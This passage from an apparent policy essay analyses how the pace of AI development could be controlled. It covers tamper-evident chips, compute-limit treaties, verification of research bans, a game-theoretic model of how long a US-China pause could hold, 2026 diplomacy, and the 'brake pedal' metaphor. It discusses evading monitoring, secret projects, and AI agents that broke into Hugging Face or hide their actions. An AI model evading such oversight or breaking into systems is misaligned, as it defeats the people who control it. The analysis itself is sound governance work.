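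IFP, Fist and Khan's think tank, wants the government to start building the tools anyway. Its report recommends that CAISI and the industry jointly develop prototypes, share test hardware and build one fully verifiable data centre. IFP also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring other countries' computing power without their cooperation. These are sensible, low-regret investments because a company could use the same tools to prove it had kept a voluntary promise.

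A remote off-switch would be much more controversial than a meter. Most of the leading chip designers are American, so other countries would see a switch as a way for Washington to shut down their economies. Some proposals would require several governments to approve a shutdown order, but nobody has worked out the details, such as what happens when one government doesn't answer. Detailed monitoring also threatens the privacy of people who use the chips for ordinary work.

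### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

A tamper-proof device would resist every attack. Nobody can promise this for a chip when an opponent holds it and can use a national laboratory to attack it. A tamper-evident device only has to show afterwards that somebody interfered with it. The seals that the International Atomic Energy Agency puts on nuclear equipment work this way. They are easy to cut, but the next inspector will notice.

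Ansari argues that chips should meet the second standard, and that the protection they need depends on the likely attacker. A company trying to avoid licence fees will mostly look for software flaws, and existing security features can largely deal with those. A well-funded criminal group might attack some chips physically. Protection against either is good enough if cheating costs more than complying. A government can defeat almost any protection on a single chip, but would find it very hard to alter thousands without leaving traces.

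Random inspections take advantage of this. Suppose a country has altered 2,000 of its 100,000 declared chips, and inspectors take 150 to a laboratory. The chance that they find at least one altered chip is

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%.

If the country has altered only 100 chips, the chance falls to 14%. Those 100 chips would take more than nine months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors could return several times before the run finished.

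Tamper evidence would not reveal a hidden weakness that a government inserted while the chips were being designed or made, because every chip would look untouched. Ansari considers this a more serious threat than attacks on individual chips. Inspectors would also have to examine the factories and the original designs. Even when tampering does leave evidence, it is useful only if inspectors find it in time to act. If they find a broken seal six months after the tampering, the owner might already have used the chips to train a dangerous model.

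### Two designs for a worldwide halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, combines these methods into a complete draft treaty. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so nobody could legally train an equivalent model from scratch.

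The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first members of an Executive Council with the power to change the rules. Intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, power data and whistleblowers to search for existing chips. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the monitored chips, because the draft doesn't assume that on-chip mechanisms exist. People could keep using today's models.

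The two chip limits leave a gap in monitoring. An owner could legally keep sixteen H100s at home, where at 40% utilisation they would perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days. From then on the run would need approval, but no inspector would be there to see it. A forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take those chips about five years, so the gap matters mainly for the medium-sized runs that the treaty is meant to monitor.

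Better training methods are a bigger problem for the draft. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate of efficiency gains, which the draft rounds to a factor of three a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need less than 10²² in a little over four years and could then be trained without approval. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable even if it were possible. They therefore also want to prohibit research that advances frontier AI or helps people evade monitoring.

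Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their treaty the world would give up some benefits of better AI and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might leak secrets, and the halt would hurt industry and financial markets. They say that central control of computing and the tracking of researchers could also help an authoritarian government, but they think a race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny. The halt might last for decades, ending only when conditions were safe, which might require several years of proven success in alignment research. They also acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist, and they suggest building up to it in stages, beginning with transparency.

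Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a similar system, a "pause button" that takes most of its mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart. They group these mechanisms into technical limits on chips, supply chain tracing, and legal controls such as export rules and production quotas. They compare the system to taxation, in which lawmakers define what people owe, employers withhold tax in advance, and auditors look for evasion afterwards. Similarly, governments would set a compute limit, chips would block runs that exceed it, and inspectors would check for illegal runs.

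The two designs differ in what they need before they can start. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare their three groups of mechanisms to the legs of a tripod, which would collapse if any one were missing. The technical leg includes tamper-proof caps on FLOP, and chips that stop working properly unless someone renews their licence. Engineers have not built either to the standard a treaty would need. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that the hardware isn't ready but still say that credible mechanisms already exist, which seems too optimistic for that leg. The MIRI draft could start earlier because people do the checking until the hardware is ready.

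The pause button would intrude less on scientists than the MIRI draft, because it responds to better training methods by lowering the compute limit, while the MIRI draft tries to stop people from discovering them. Lowering the limit is simpler to enforce for a few years, but the limit has to cover smaller and smaller computers over time. The pause button therefore suits a short halt better than one that lasts for decades.

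### Why research is harder to check than chips

Research is harder to monitor than chips, which are physical objects that are made and sold, because a better training method may begin as an idea in one person's head and need only a tiny experiment to test it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of them needed fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP, to develop. Both figures are below the limits in the MIRI draft treaty, so researchers could have made about half of these discoveries on computers that the treaty would leave unmonitored.

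However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone who wants to advance the frontier eventually needs more chips. Few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. If the research became a crime, most companies and investors would abandon it. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative.

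Scher lists 28 measures that might help, some of which only discourage violations. They fall into four groups: finding secret projects, watching organisations that have declared themselves, checking what known chips are doing, and keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. He thinks whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are the best ways to find a secret project. The US Securities and Exchange Commission offers a model for rewarding whistleblowers. It pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that countries could also offer whistleblowers and their families asylum.

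For declared organisations such as OpenAI, he prefers automated checks. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it had found forbidden research, which would protect trade secrets. The inspectors would have to make sure that the company hadn't withheld any code and that nobody could trick the system into missing a violation. They could also station auditors inside the company, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done at every American nuclear plant since 1978.

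Another promising check is possible because large training runs need large clusters. Before a run on a monitored cluster, the developer would submit its code, and reviewers would look for methods unknown before the ban. A secret laboratory might still discover something, but it could not use the discovery on the world's biggest computers without revealing itself. Testing new models could also reveal violations. If the models improved after work on better methods had supposedly stopped, inspectors would know to investigate.

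All of this requires a definition of forbidden research, which Scher deliberately leaves open. Counting chips requires little judgement, but inspectors could disagree in good faith about whether a paper on making models cheaper to run also helps to make them more capable. A vague ban might deter people from useful work and still leave a clever violator with an excuse. Scher also warns that governments could use some of these powers for political repression. For example, secret police could use software that reads everything a scientist writes.

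The hardest case is a data centre that nobody knows about, and it gets harder as AI takes over the research. Suppose that each member of a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in any given year. With 200 members, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

With ten people and thousands of AI agents, it is below 10%. Before AI can do most of the work, a secret project needs chips and rare experts, and intelligence agencies can look for both. Afterwards it needs little more than chips and a copy of a capable model. The best time to start checking research is therefore while it still requires many people.

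## Whether a limit survives a rival

A limit that inspectors can check can still fail if a competitor never accepted it. If one developer or country slows down alone, someone less careful may take the lead, and the limit would then increase the danger it was meant to reduce. This is the strongest objection to any control mechanism, and Kaplan and Amodei have both relied on it. Its force depends on who the rival is and how far behind they are.

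### Rival companies and rival countries

Amodei estimates that American AI companies are a few months apart and at most 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project uses an American lead of 4 to 8 months. Both estimates are judgements, and the gaps are hard to measure because the best models may be unreleased.

A company that stops development alone for long will probably lose its place because its rivals are close behind. But one law could bind every American developer at once, so the objection about rival companies supports legislation. No legislature can bind both the United States and China, however. A limit on American companies alone would be safe only while the United States kept its lead, and a joint limit would need an agreement that both governments would rather keep than break.

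In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) works out how long each arrangement might last, using a model of a leading country and a follower six months behind it.

### How long a country could stop alone

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower might seem to need six months to catch up. It needs longer, because the closer it gets, the less there is left to copy. If *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts, then

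catch-up time = lead × ((1 + *u*) / *u*) × ln(1 + *u*).

A follower that gets four fifths of its progress from diffusion has *u* = 4, so it needs

6 × 1.25 × ln 5 ≈ 12 months.

This formula keeps research speeds constant. In Gan's full model, research accelerates as AI improves, and the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from diffusion. Gan inferred this share from the AI Futures Project's 12-month catch-up time rather than measuring it.

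If these figures are roughly right, a country with a six-month lead could halt for almost a year and still be ahead, which considerably weakens the objection to short pauses. The leader could also slow down instead of halting. At full speed it uses half its compute to make AI more capable, and it could cut that share to 0.85% and still finish first.

But a leader that stays ahead still faces a high risk of catastrophe, such as losing control of AI. Gan estimates the chance at 80% if both countries race and 72% if the leader slows to that minimum. Most of the remaining danger comes from the follower, which continues at full speed. If the leader instead halts for 12 months and puts the freed compute into safety research, the chance falls to 29%. This large drop depends on the assumption that the first country to build AI better than human scientists ends the danger from both countries, perhaps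 by intervening against the other's programme. If the follower's programme runs to completion anyway, the leader's pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%.

Some domestic limits make things worse in the model. One requires researchers to use AI models from a fixed number of months earlier, much like Amodei's waiting period. It lowers the danger from the leader's programme alone from 75% to 68%, but raises the combined danger from both countries from 80% to 87%. The rule slows the leader most when AI is already very capable, which lets the follower get close at the most dangerous stage. All these percentages depend on the AI Futures Project's judgement that unrestrained development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the comparisons between policies are more informative than the percentages themselves.

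### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

If both countries halt, neither gains on the other, and both can continue safety research. But either could cheat. The response window is the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance before it becomes decisive. Gan treats the leader's window as the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart.

He assumes that each country's compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. Secret research that began a year into the pause would therefore start twice as fast as research that began on the first day. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. The gap between the two countries' models stays the same throughout, so a government that compared only the models would not notice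 that it had less time to react.

Gan then asks when both countries would rather keep the pause than race. He gives each outcome a value in arbitrary units. A joint pause is worth 2.5 to each country before the cost of monitoring, and an open race is worth 1.0. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If its rival catches it in time, the rival restarts and the cheat gets only the 1.0 of a race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches about 32%, because

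0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5.

If monitoring would uncover a secret advance at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance of catching it within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). This reaches 32% when *m* × *w* = 0.383, so a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, and neither will pay more than 1.5, the amount by which a pause beats a race. The most they will accept is therefore *m* = 1.5/27 ≈ 0.0556, and the window must be at least

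0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.

The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, the two countries could still deter cheating, but they would rather race than do what deterrence requires. Even before then, an agreement is possible but not guaranteed, because each country will still race if it expects the other to.

A 32% chance of detection is also poor protection, since a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. If both countries paid the most they were willing to, the chance of catching a cheat on the first day would be

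1 − e^(−0.0556 × 12) ≈ 49%.

In this example, a government that insisted on even odds of catching its rival could never sign.

### Which assumptions set the date

Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and that his dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. The dates are more useful for seeing what makes an agreement last longer or end sooner.

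| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries would keep the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, where the calculation stops applying |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A restart takes two months to organise | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader's own cheating also gets faster as compute grows | 12.4 |
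| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | Never |
| Unrestrained development takes 36 months instead of 18 | 19.1 |

Cheaper monitoring may still work at month 31.8, because a cheater could not catch up in the roughly four months left before the planned three-year pause ends.

The cost of monitoring and the growth of compute affect the date most. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Inspections might also reveal secrets that help an enemy, which he notes is one explanation of why arms control is so rare. The true cost could therefore be much higher than he assumes. Governments can change the growth of compute. If they also stopped adding chips during the pause, the response window would not shrink in his model.

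The result also depends on how dangerous governments think a race would be. The values above assume a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. When Gan substitutes the 80% from his own simulations, the injured country would at first rather stay paused than restart, so its threat to restart is not believable, and a pause holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If he instead assumes a 25% chance, a pause is worth so little that neither country will pay for monitoring beyond the first few days. Agreement is easiest when both governments are worried enough to pay for monitoring but not too frightened to restart.

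Gan also treats overtaking the frozen frontier as decisive, but it may not be. In his own simulation, a follower that cheats for the whole three years gets ahead, but the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to reach AI that is better than human scientists. If finishing first is what matters, the follower's cheating fails and the 18.9-month limit matters little.

### Plan A's five-year pause

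*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, gives a detailed scenario for a much longer agreement. It calls the scenario Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to develop AI together at a controlled speed. They pause in 2035, with AI at the level of the best human experts, and start again in 2040. The scenario assumes that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the agreement.

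During the pause, huge numbers of expert-level AI systems, confined to guarded data centres, would work on alignment. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed some of the writing to the scenario, explains that the two governments would take joint control of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move nearly all of those to data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

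Five years is more than three times as long as the pause in Gan's main example could last. If the compute available for cheating doubled every six months for five years, it would grow about a thousandfold and research would become 32 times as fast. By a rough calculation from his figures, the follower could then catch up in about a month, and monitoring would have to cost less than a fifth of what he assumes. Plan A's pause comes at a higher level of capability than Gan's, so these figures only roughly indicate how hard a five-year pause would be.

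Plan A addresses this problem by preventing a cheater from getting more chips. On Gan's assumptions, a project with 1.5% of the follower's compute would do research at √0.015, or about 12%, of the usual speed. The constant-speed formula then gives a catch-up time of about 26 months instead of 12, and this would not shrink later unless the project found more chips or better methods. That is still less than five years, but the secret project would only have matched a frozen frontier, and its rival could run equally good models on far more chips. The project would still be far from winning, which helps explain why the AI Futures Project estimates a much longer time.

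The two governments would therefore have to keep new chips out of secret projects for the whole five years. They would also have to slow the spread of better methods, because university-grade hardware may eventually be enough to train dangerous AI, as Astral Codex Ten warns. Plan A would make this harder by opening up AI research so that each side could see what the other was doing. A secret project could read the same research, and in Gan's model the follower makes most of its progress by copying.

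The agreement would also have to survive at least two American presidential elections between 2029 and 2040, one of them during the pause. Astral Codex Ten accepts that such deals tend to collapse, and says the two countries should therefore develop AI as fast as they safely can and finish within a decade or two.

The review *Plan A by AI 2040* notes that AI will be of little help with enforcement when the agreement starts but may help much more later, especially if reliable lie detection becomes possible. Gan's calculation suggests instead that the agreement is strongest at the start. Both effects could be real. The pause would become more stable if the cost of monitoring fell faster than the time needed to cheat.

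### What a country could do about a breach

A country that finds its rival cheating can restart its own development without anyone's permission, and a prompt restart keeps the rival from taking the lead. In Gan's example, the threat to restart is believable because restarting is worth 1.0 to the cheated country and waiting is worth only 0.6. But carrying out the threat brings back the race that both countries wanted to avoid.

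The restart also has to be fast. Gan finds that if a restart takes one month to organise, a pause remains stable only until month 14.8, instead of month 18.9. Each country would therefore want to keep its research teams and computers ready, but this would also let it cheat quickly.

Economic sanctions would avoid a full return to racing, but they tend to work slowly, and a country that cheats with a seven-month project may already have all the chips it needs. Sabotaging or bombing its data centre would be faster, but it could start a war between nuclear powers. Plan A is meant to reduce the need for force by placing each side's newest computers on territory that the other side can reach. A country that broke the agreement would then risk losing the hardware it needed to benefit from cheating.

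All of these responses are dangerous if the accusation is wrong. Gan assumes that every finding is true. Suppose instead that monitoring raises a false alarm in 2% of months. Over a three-year pause, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.98³⁶ ≈ 52%.

If every alarm led to a restart, a false alarm would probably end the pause. The agreement should therefore give the accused country a few days to admit inspectors before anyone restarts. A few days is a small part of a seven-month window.

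Short terms would also help. If the pause ends before a cheating follower can catch up, the leader will still be ahead when development resumes, even if it never detected the cheating. On Gan's figures, the two countries could agree to four consecutive six-month terms. A fifth, beginning at month 24, would be too long, because the follower could then catch up in 5.74 months. Renewing the pause works only if a thorough inspection before each new term shows that nobody has been cheating, since otherwise a secret project could continue from one term to the next.

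Nuclear arms control is a precedent for much of this. Gan cites an American assessment of the START treaty that distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having time to respond. New START, the treaty's successor, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. A country that hid 50 more would have exceeded the limit by about 3%, and its rival could still have destroyed it in retaliation. Small violations therefore mattered little, and inspectors didn't have to catch every one.

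The comparison with nuclear arms control fails because a small hidden AI project, unlike a hidden warhead, might improve its own methods until it was no longer small. Inspectors would therefore have to find it earlier. A fixed number of chips can also do more each year as methods improve, whereas missiles don't become several times more powerful in their silos. The political precedent is discouraging too. Russia suspended New START in 2023 during the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. A dispute over Taiwan could lead a country to suspend an AI agreement in the same way, even if its inspections were working well.

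### Restricting China's chips while asking for its help

The United States currently tries to hold China back and to work with it. IFP recommends doing both. It wants tighter controls on chips and chip-making equipment, and more effort to stop rivals from training their models on the outputs of American ones. It also wants the government to work with China on guidelines for managing rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. IFP argues that a longer American lead would provide more time and leverage.

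Scher and Thiergart add that export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments would have to join an agreement. If the controls were strong and nobody could steal American models, the United States might not need an agreement for a while, because it could limit frontier AI through its own laws.

Gan's model partly supports this. Cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, and halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. In his simpler formula, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. Better protection against theft is therefore as useful as a similar cut in the follower's research speed, and China would find it harder to object to American companies guarding their secrets.

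But controls can make an agreement less attractive to China. Gan's main example gives the two countries equal shares of control over the future if they race. If the leader would get 55% instead, the follower gains less from a pause that preserves that split, and the last month of a stable pause falls from 18.9 to 10.8. The same change raises the shortest workable response window by about two months, more than the month and a half gained by cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter.

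Astral Codex Ten reports the opposite expectation, that China would accept Plan A because it is behind and the agreement would enforce a tie. The difference lies in what the agreement offers. Pressure on China makes signing more attractive if the agreement promises equality, but reduces what China gains by signing if it locks in an American lead. Using chip controls as leverage therefore makes sense only if Washington is prepared to give up some of the lead those controls protect.

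Controls also encourage China to make its own chips. American companies would have no sales records for those chips, so any agreement would depend more heavily on Chinese cooperation to find them.

The conflict became obvious in November. On the 16th, the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips through data centres in other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Yet Trump had reportedly put off tougher limits to avoid insulting his hosts. He also suggested that Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three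 years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, and agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' official versions of the announcement, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and China calls it AI. China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

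On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Nine days later in Shenzhen, Xi called for more coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Bessent afterwards announced the most specific result, an agreement between the two presidents that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

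None of this limits how fast either country develops AI. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed and would not allow any global regulation that could control or restrain the technology, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he says China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes it reluctant to accept limits.

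The incident channel could still be useful. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a quick explanation might keep China from treating the accident as an attack. The channel could later carry questions about a suspected breach of a pause. But Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which to share. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

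Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Their trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, so they are unlikely to discuss anything close to a five-year pause. They could more realistically name the officials who will answer the incident channel and let technical staff from both countries test a way to count chips at one data centre in each.

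## What the vehicle metaphor conveys and leaves out

The mechanisms people have proposed for controlling the pace of AI development consist mostly of laws, inspections, meters and treaties, which are unlike anything in a car. Officials counting chips at a data centre, for example, would not look much like a driver pressing a brake pedal. The metaphor still matters because it gives people who will never read a proposal a rough idea of what to expect from one.

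In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people use metaphors to think as well as to decorate their speech. People match the parts of a familiar thing with the parts of an unfamiliar one, then apply conclusions about the first to the second. Someone who thinks of time as money concludes that people can waste, save or budget an hour. Some conclusions fail, since nobody can deposit a spare hour and withdraw it next year. Listeners can't tell from the metaphor alone which conclusions will fail, so they have to check.

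### The car, part by part

Mint's *AI needs brake pedal* quotes Clark as wanting the option to "take your foot off the gas and put your foot on the brake". He mentioned only the pedals, and his listeners imagine the rest of the car.

| Part of the car | Counterpart in AI | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Company leaders or governments | Many people are driving, and they disagree |
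| Gas pedal | Money, chips and AI that does research | AI may come to press this pedal itself |
| Brake pedal | A control mechanism | No single pedal stops everyone |
| Speed | How fast models become more capable | There is no agreed unit |
| Road | The course of AI development | Nobody has driven it before |
| Passengers | The public | Most of them never chose to get in |
| Other cars | Rival companies and countries | They can copy the leader's engine while moving |

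The metaphor correctly conveys that speed and the ability to stop are separate, which was Clark's point, and that the brakes have to be in the car before the driver needs them. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, goes further. According to the introduction to his lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he thinks developers should probably slow down now, until the security and governance needed to hit the brakes later are in place.

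The economist Joseph Schumpeter pointed out in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that cars go faster because they have brakes. Fist and Khan similarly hope that good preparation might let AI advance faster. Schumpeter was defending the restrictive practices of large companies, so his example may not reassure people who suspect AI companies of wanting protection from competition.

The brake pedal fits less well, because every AI company already has one, and OpenAI used its own twice in 2026. The industry lacks something more like a traffic light, which stops everyone at the same junction and is visible to all drivers. Favaro and Clark's condition for slowing down, that other developers verifiably do the same, fits this comparison. Someone has to set up such a system and catch developers who ignore it. An international system also requires countries to agree to it, which could take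 years of negotiation.

A driver can read a car's speed from a dial, but no instrument shows how dangerous an AI model is. Benchmarks mostly measure what a model can do. Amodei acknowledges that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models, according to Olson's *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (2026). The metaphor also leaves out Altman and Brockman's limit on how far AI gets ahead of people, because a car and its passengers move together.

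An ordinary car does not resist its brakes, but a brake for AI may have to work on a system that hides what it is doing. Clark made fun of this difference in 2025, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). He imagined Ford publishing a paper about the "car as an adversary" and admitting that it could not rule out a car deciding to run over crowds of people.

AI development also differs from driving in who is in control. A carmaker sells the car to somebody else to drive, but AI companies build the models, decide how fast to develop them and run most of the tests. "Put your foot on the brake" therefore sounds like advice to the companies, even when the speaker wants a government to be able to stop them.

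### Cliffs, fog and mountain roads

People who want opposite policies use the same car metaphor. Common Dreams quotes Sanders as saying that when you are racing towards a cliff, "you don't just ease up on the gas ...", you hit the brakes. The cliff makes stopping the only sane choice, because everyone can see the edge and nobody survives the fall. The metaphor fits his temporary pause better than his permanent ban, which would be more like closing the road.

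Amodei describes a "most treacherous stretch of the journey", where people have to steer well and also slow down. A treacherous stretch ends, so the metaphor suggests slowing for a while and then speeding up again. He offers it in place of the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Unlike someone rolling dice, a driver can lower the risk by being careful. But the metaphor fits only if the road gets easier later. If more capable AI is harder to control, the most dangerous part may come at the end.

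Olle Häggström imagines the car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, driven by someone who does not know where the edge is. He first compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After the announcement of the 14-day wait, he changed the 50 to 85 and repeated that the driver needs to stop (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

Some road-safety arithmetic helps to locate the disagreement. A car's stopping distance is

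*v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*),

where *v* is its speed, *t* the driver's reaction time and *a* the deceleration from braking. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, typical of a dry road, the car needs 82 metres to stop from 90 km/h, 75 metres from 85 km/h and 35 metres from 50 km/h. If the driver can see 50 metres ahead, slowing to 50 km/h prevents the fall and slowing to 85 does not. If the driver can see only one metre, even 50 km/h is much too fast.

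Amodei and Häggström therefore disagree partly about visibility, meaning whether tests can reveal a danger in time to act. Reaction time also matters, because governments tend to respond slowly. A driver who takes ten seconds to respond travels 139 metres at 50 km/h before braking.

Häggström meant his 85 km/h as a jibe, but the figure is about right. If a cycle takes 120 days, as assumed earlier, and each new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait delays the company by about seven days per cycle. The company then moves at 120/127, or 94%, of its former pace, which reduces 90 km/h to 85. If the new model speeds up research by only 30%, the equivalent is 88 km/h.

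The cliff and the fog both leave out the other drivers, who matter a great deal for policy. When a driver stops at the edge of a real canyon, the people in that car are safe. With AI, everyone is a passenger in every car, so stopping one does not save its passengers if another drives over the edge. Häggström answers that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever the others do. He also supports a strategy called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", in which a company would warn the rest by stopping. That could be right, but the case for it depends on how rivals would respond.

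### Other metaphors and the policies they suggest

Some people compare AI to nuclear technology rather than to a car. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites.

| Metaphor | Who has used it | Policy it suggests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Amodei | One legal maximum for all developers | A way to measure speed |
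| Control rod | Amodei | Damping self-improvement before it runs away | A gauge that shows when to act |
| Pause button | Al Ramiah and colleagues | A worldwide halt to large training runs | The bargaining beforehand, and what changes during the halt |
| Race | Trump | Going faster than China | A winner who loses control of the prize |
| Nuclear agency | OpenAI's leaders in 2023 | International inspections | The many harmless uses of AI chips |
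| Brakes that let a car go faster | Schumpeter, about business | Building controls to support growth | Who decides when to brake |
| Normal technology, like electricity | Narayanan and Kapoor | Resilience and ordinary regulation | A technology that might work against its users |

A waiting period is more like the EU's rule that lorry drivers take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving than like a speed limit. Once the wait is over, a company can go as fast as it likes.

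The control rod is a better comparison, though it also makes the waiting period look better than it is. Hot Air reported that Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, and The Straits Times quotes him as saying that it would "prevent [recursive self-improvement] from accelerating out of control". In a reactor, each atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. If each split causes *k* more on average, the reaction changes by a factor of *k*ⁿ over *n* generations. It grows when *k* is above 1 and dies out when *k* is below 1. Control rods absorb neutrons, which lowers *k*, and enough of them will shut the reactor down.

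A waiting period leaves *k* where it was. Each model can help its successor as much as before, but has to start later. Suppose that each generation is 1.5 times as capable as the last and that a 90-day wait allows four generations a year. Capability still grows by a factor of

1.5⁴ ≈ 5

every year. The wait has more in common with what physicists call delayed neutrons. Fewer than 1% of the neutrons in a uranium reactor appear seconds after the split instead of almost at once, and this small delay gives operators time to move the rods. Amodei's proposed agency, which could lengthen the wait or block a model, would be the rod. Anthropic's voluntary 14 days supply the delay without the agency.

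The race is the hardest metaphor to combine with slowing down, since a runner who slows down loses. But in Formula One, officials can slow every driver after a crash by sending out a safety car, which the drivers must follow without overtaking. The order stays the same but the gaps close, so the leader loses most of its lead. A joint pause could similarly reduce the United States' lead, but unlike in Formula One, no official has authority over both Washington and Beijing.

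Amodei also uses a race metaphor, the "race to the top", in which companies compete to be responsible. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in these practices. Mowshowitz likes this but objects that Anthropic also races towards superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and so encourages its rivals to join both races. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

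Comparisons with nuclear technology draw a different criticism. Making Science Public (2024) quotes a critic who thinks that regulation inspired by nuclear weapons will protect technology companies from competition without preventing anyone from building powerful AI. This is the regulatory-capture objection again, and the nuclear comparison makes it easy to overlook, because few people think about harm to small businesses when the subject is nuclear weapons.

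*Iron Makes Iron*, a Hyperdimensional piece by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, instead compares AI-assisted AI research to the way technologies have long helped to produce better versions of themselves. It notes that AI companies have long used AI to improve AI. It argues that the real danger is the narrower one of "handing over the keys" to AI, so the law should keep people in charge of AI companies and leave most AI-assisted research alone. Amodei agrees that much of this research is mundane, but he describes self-improvement as a spectrum. Handing over the keys suggests a single event, but a company could also hand over control one routine task at a time.

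### How analogies steer the law

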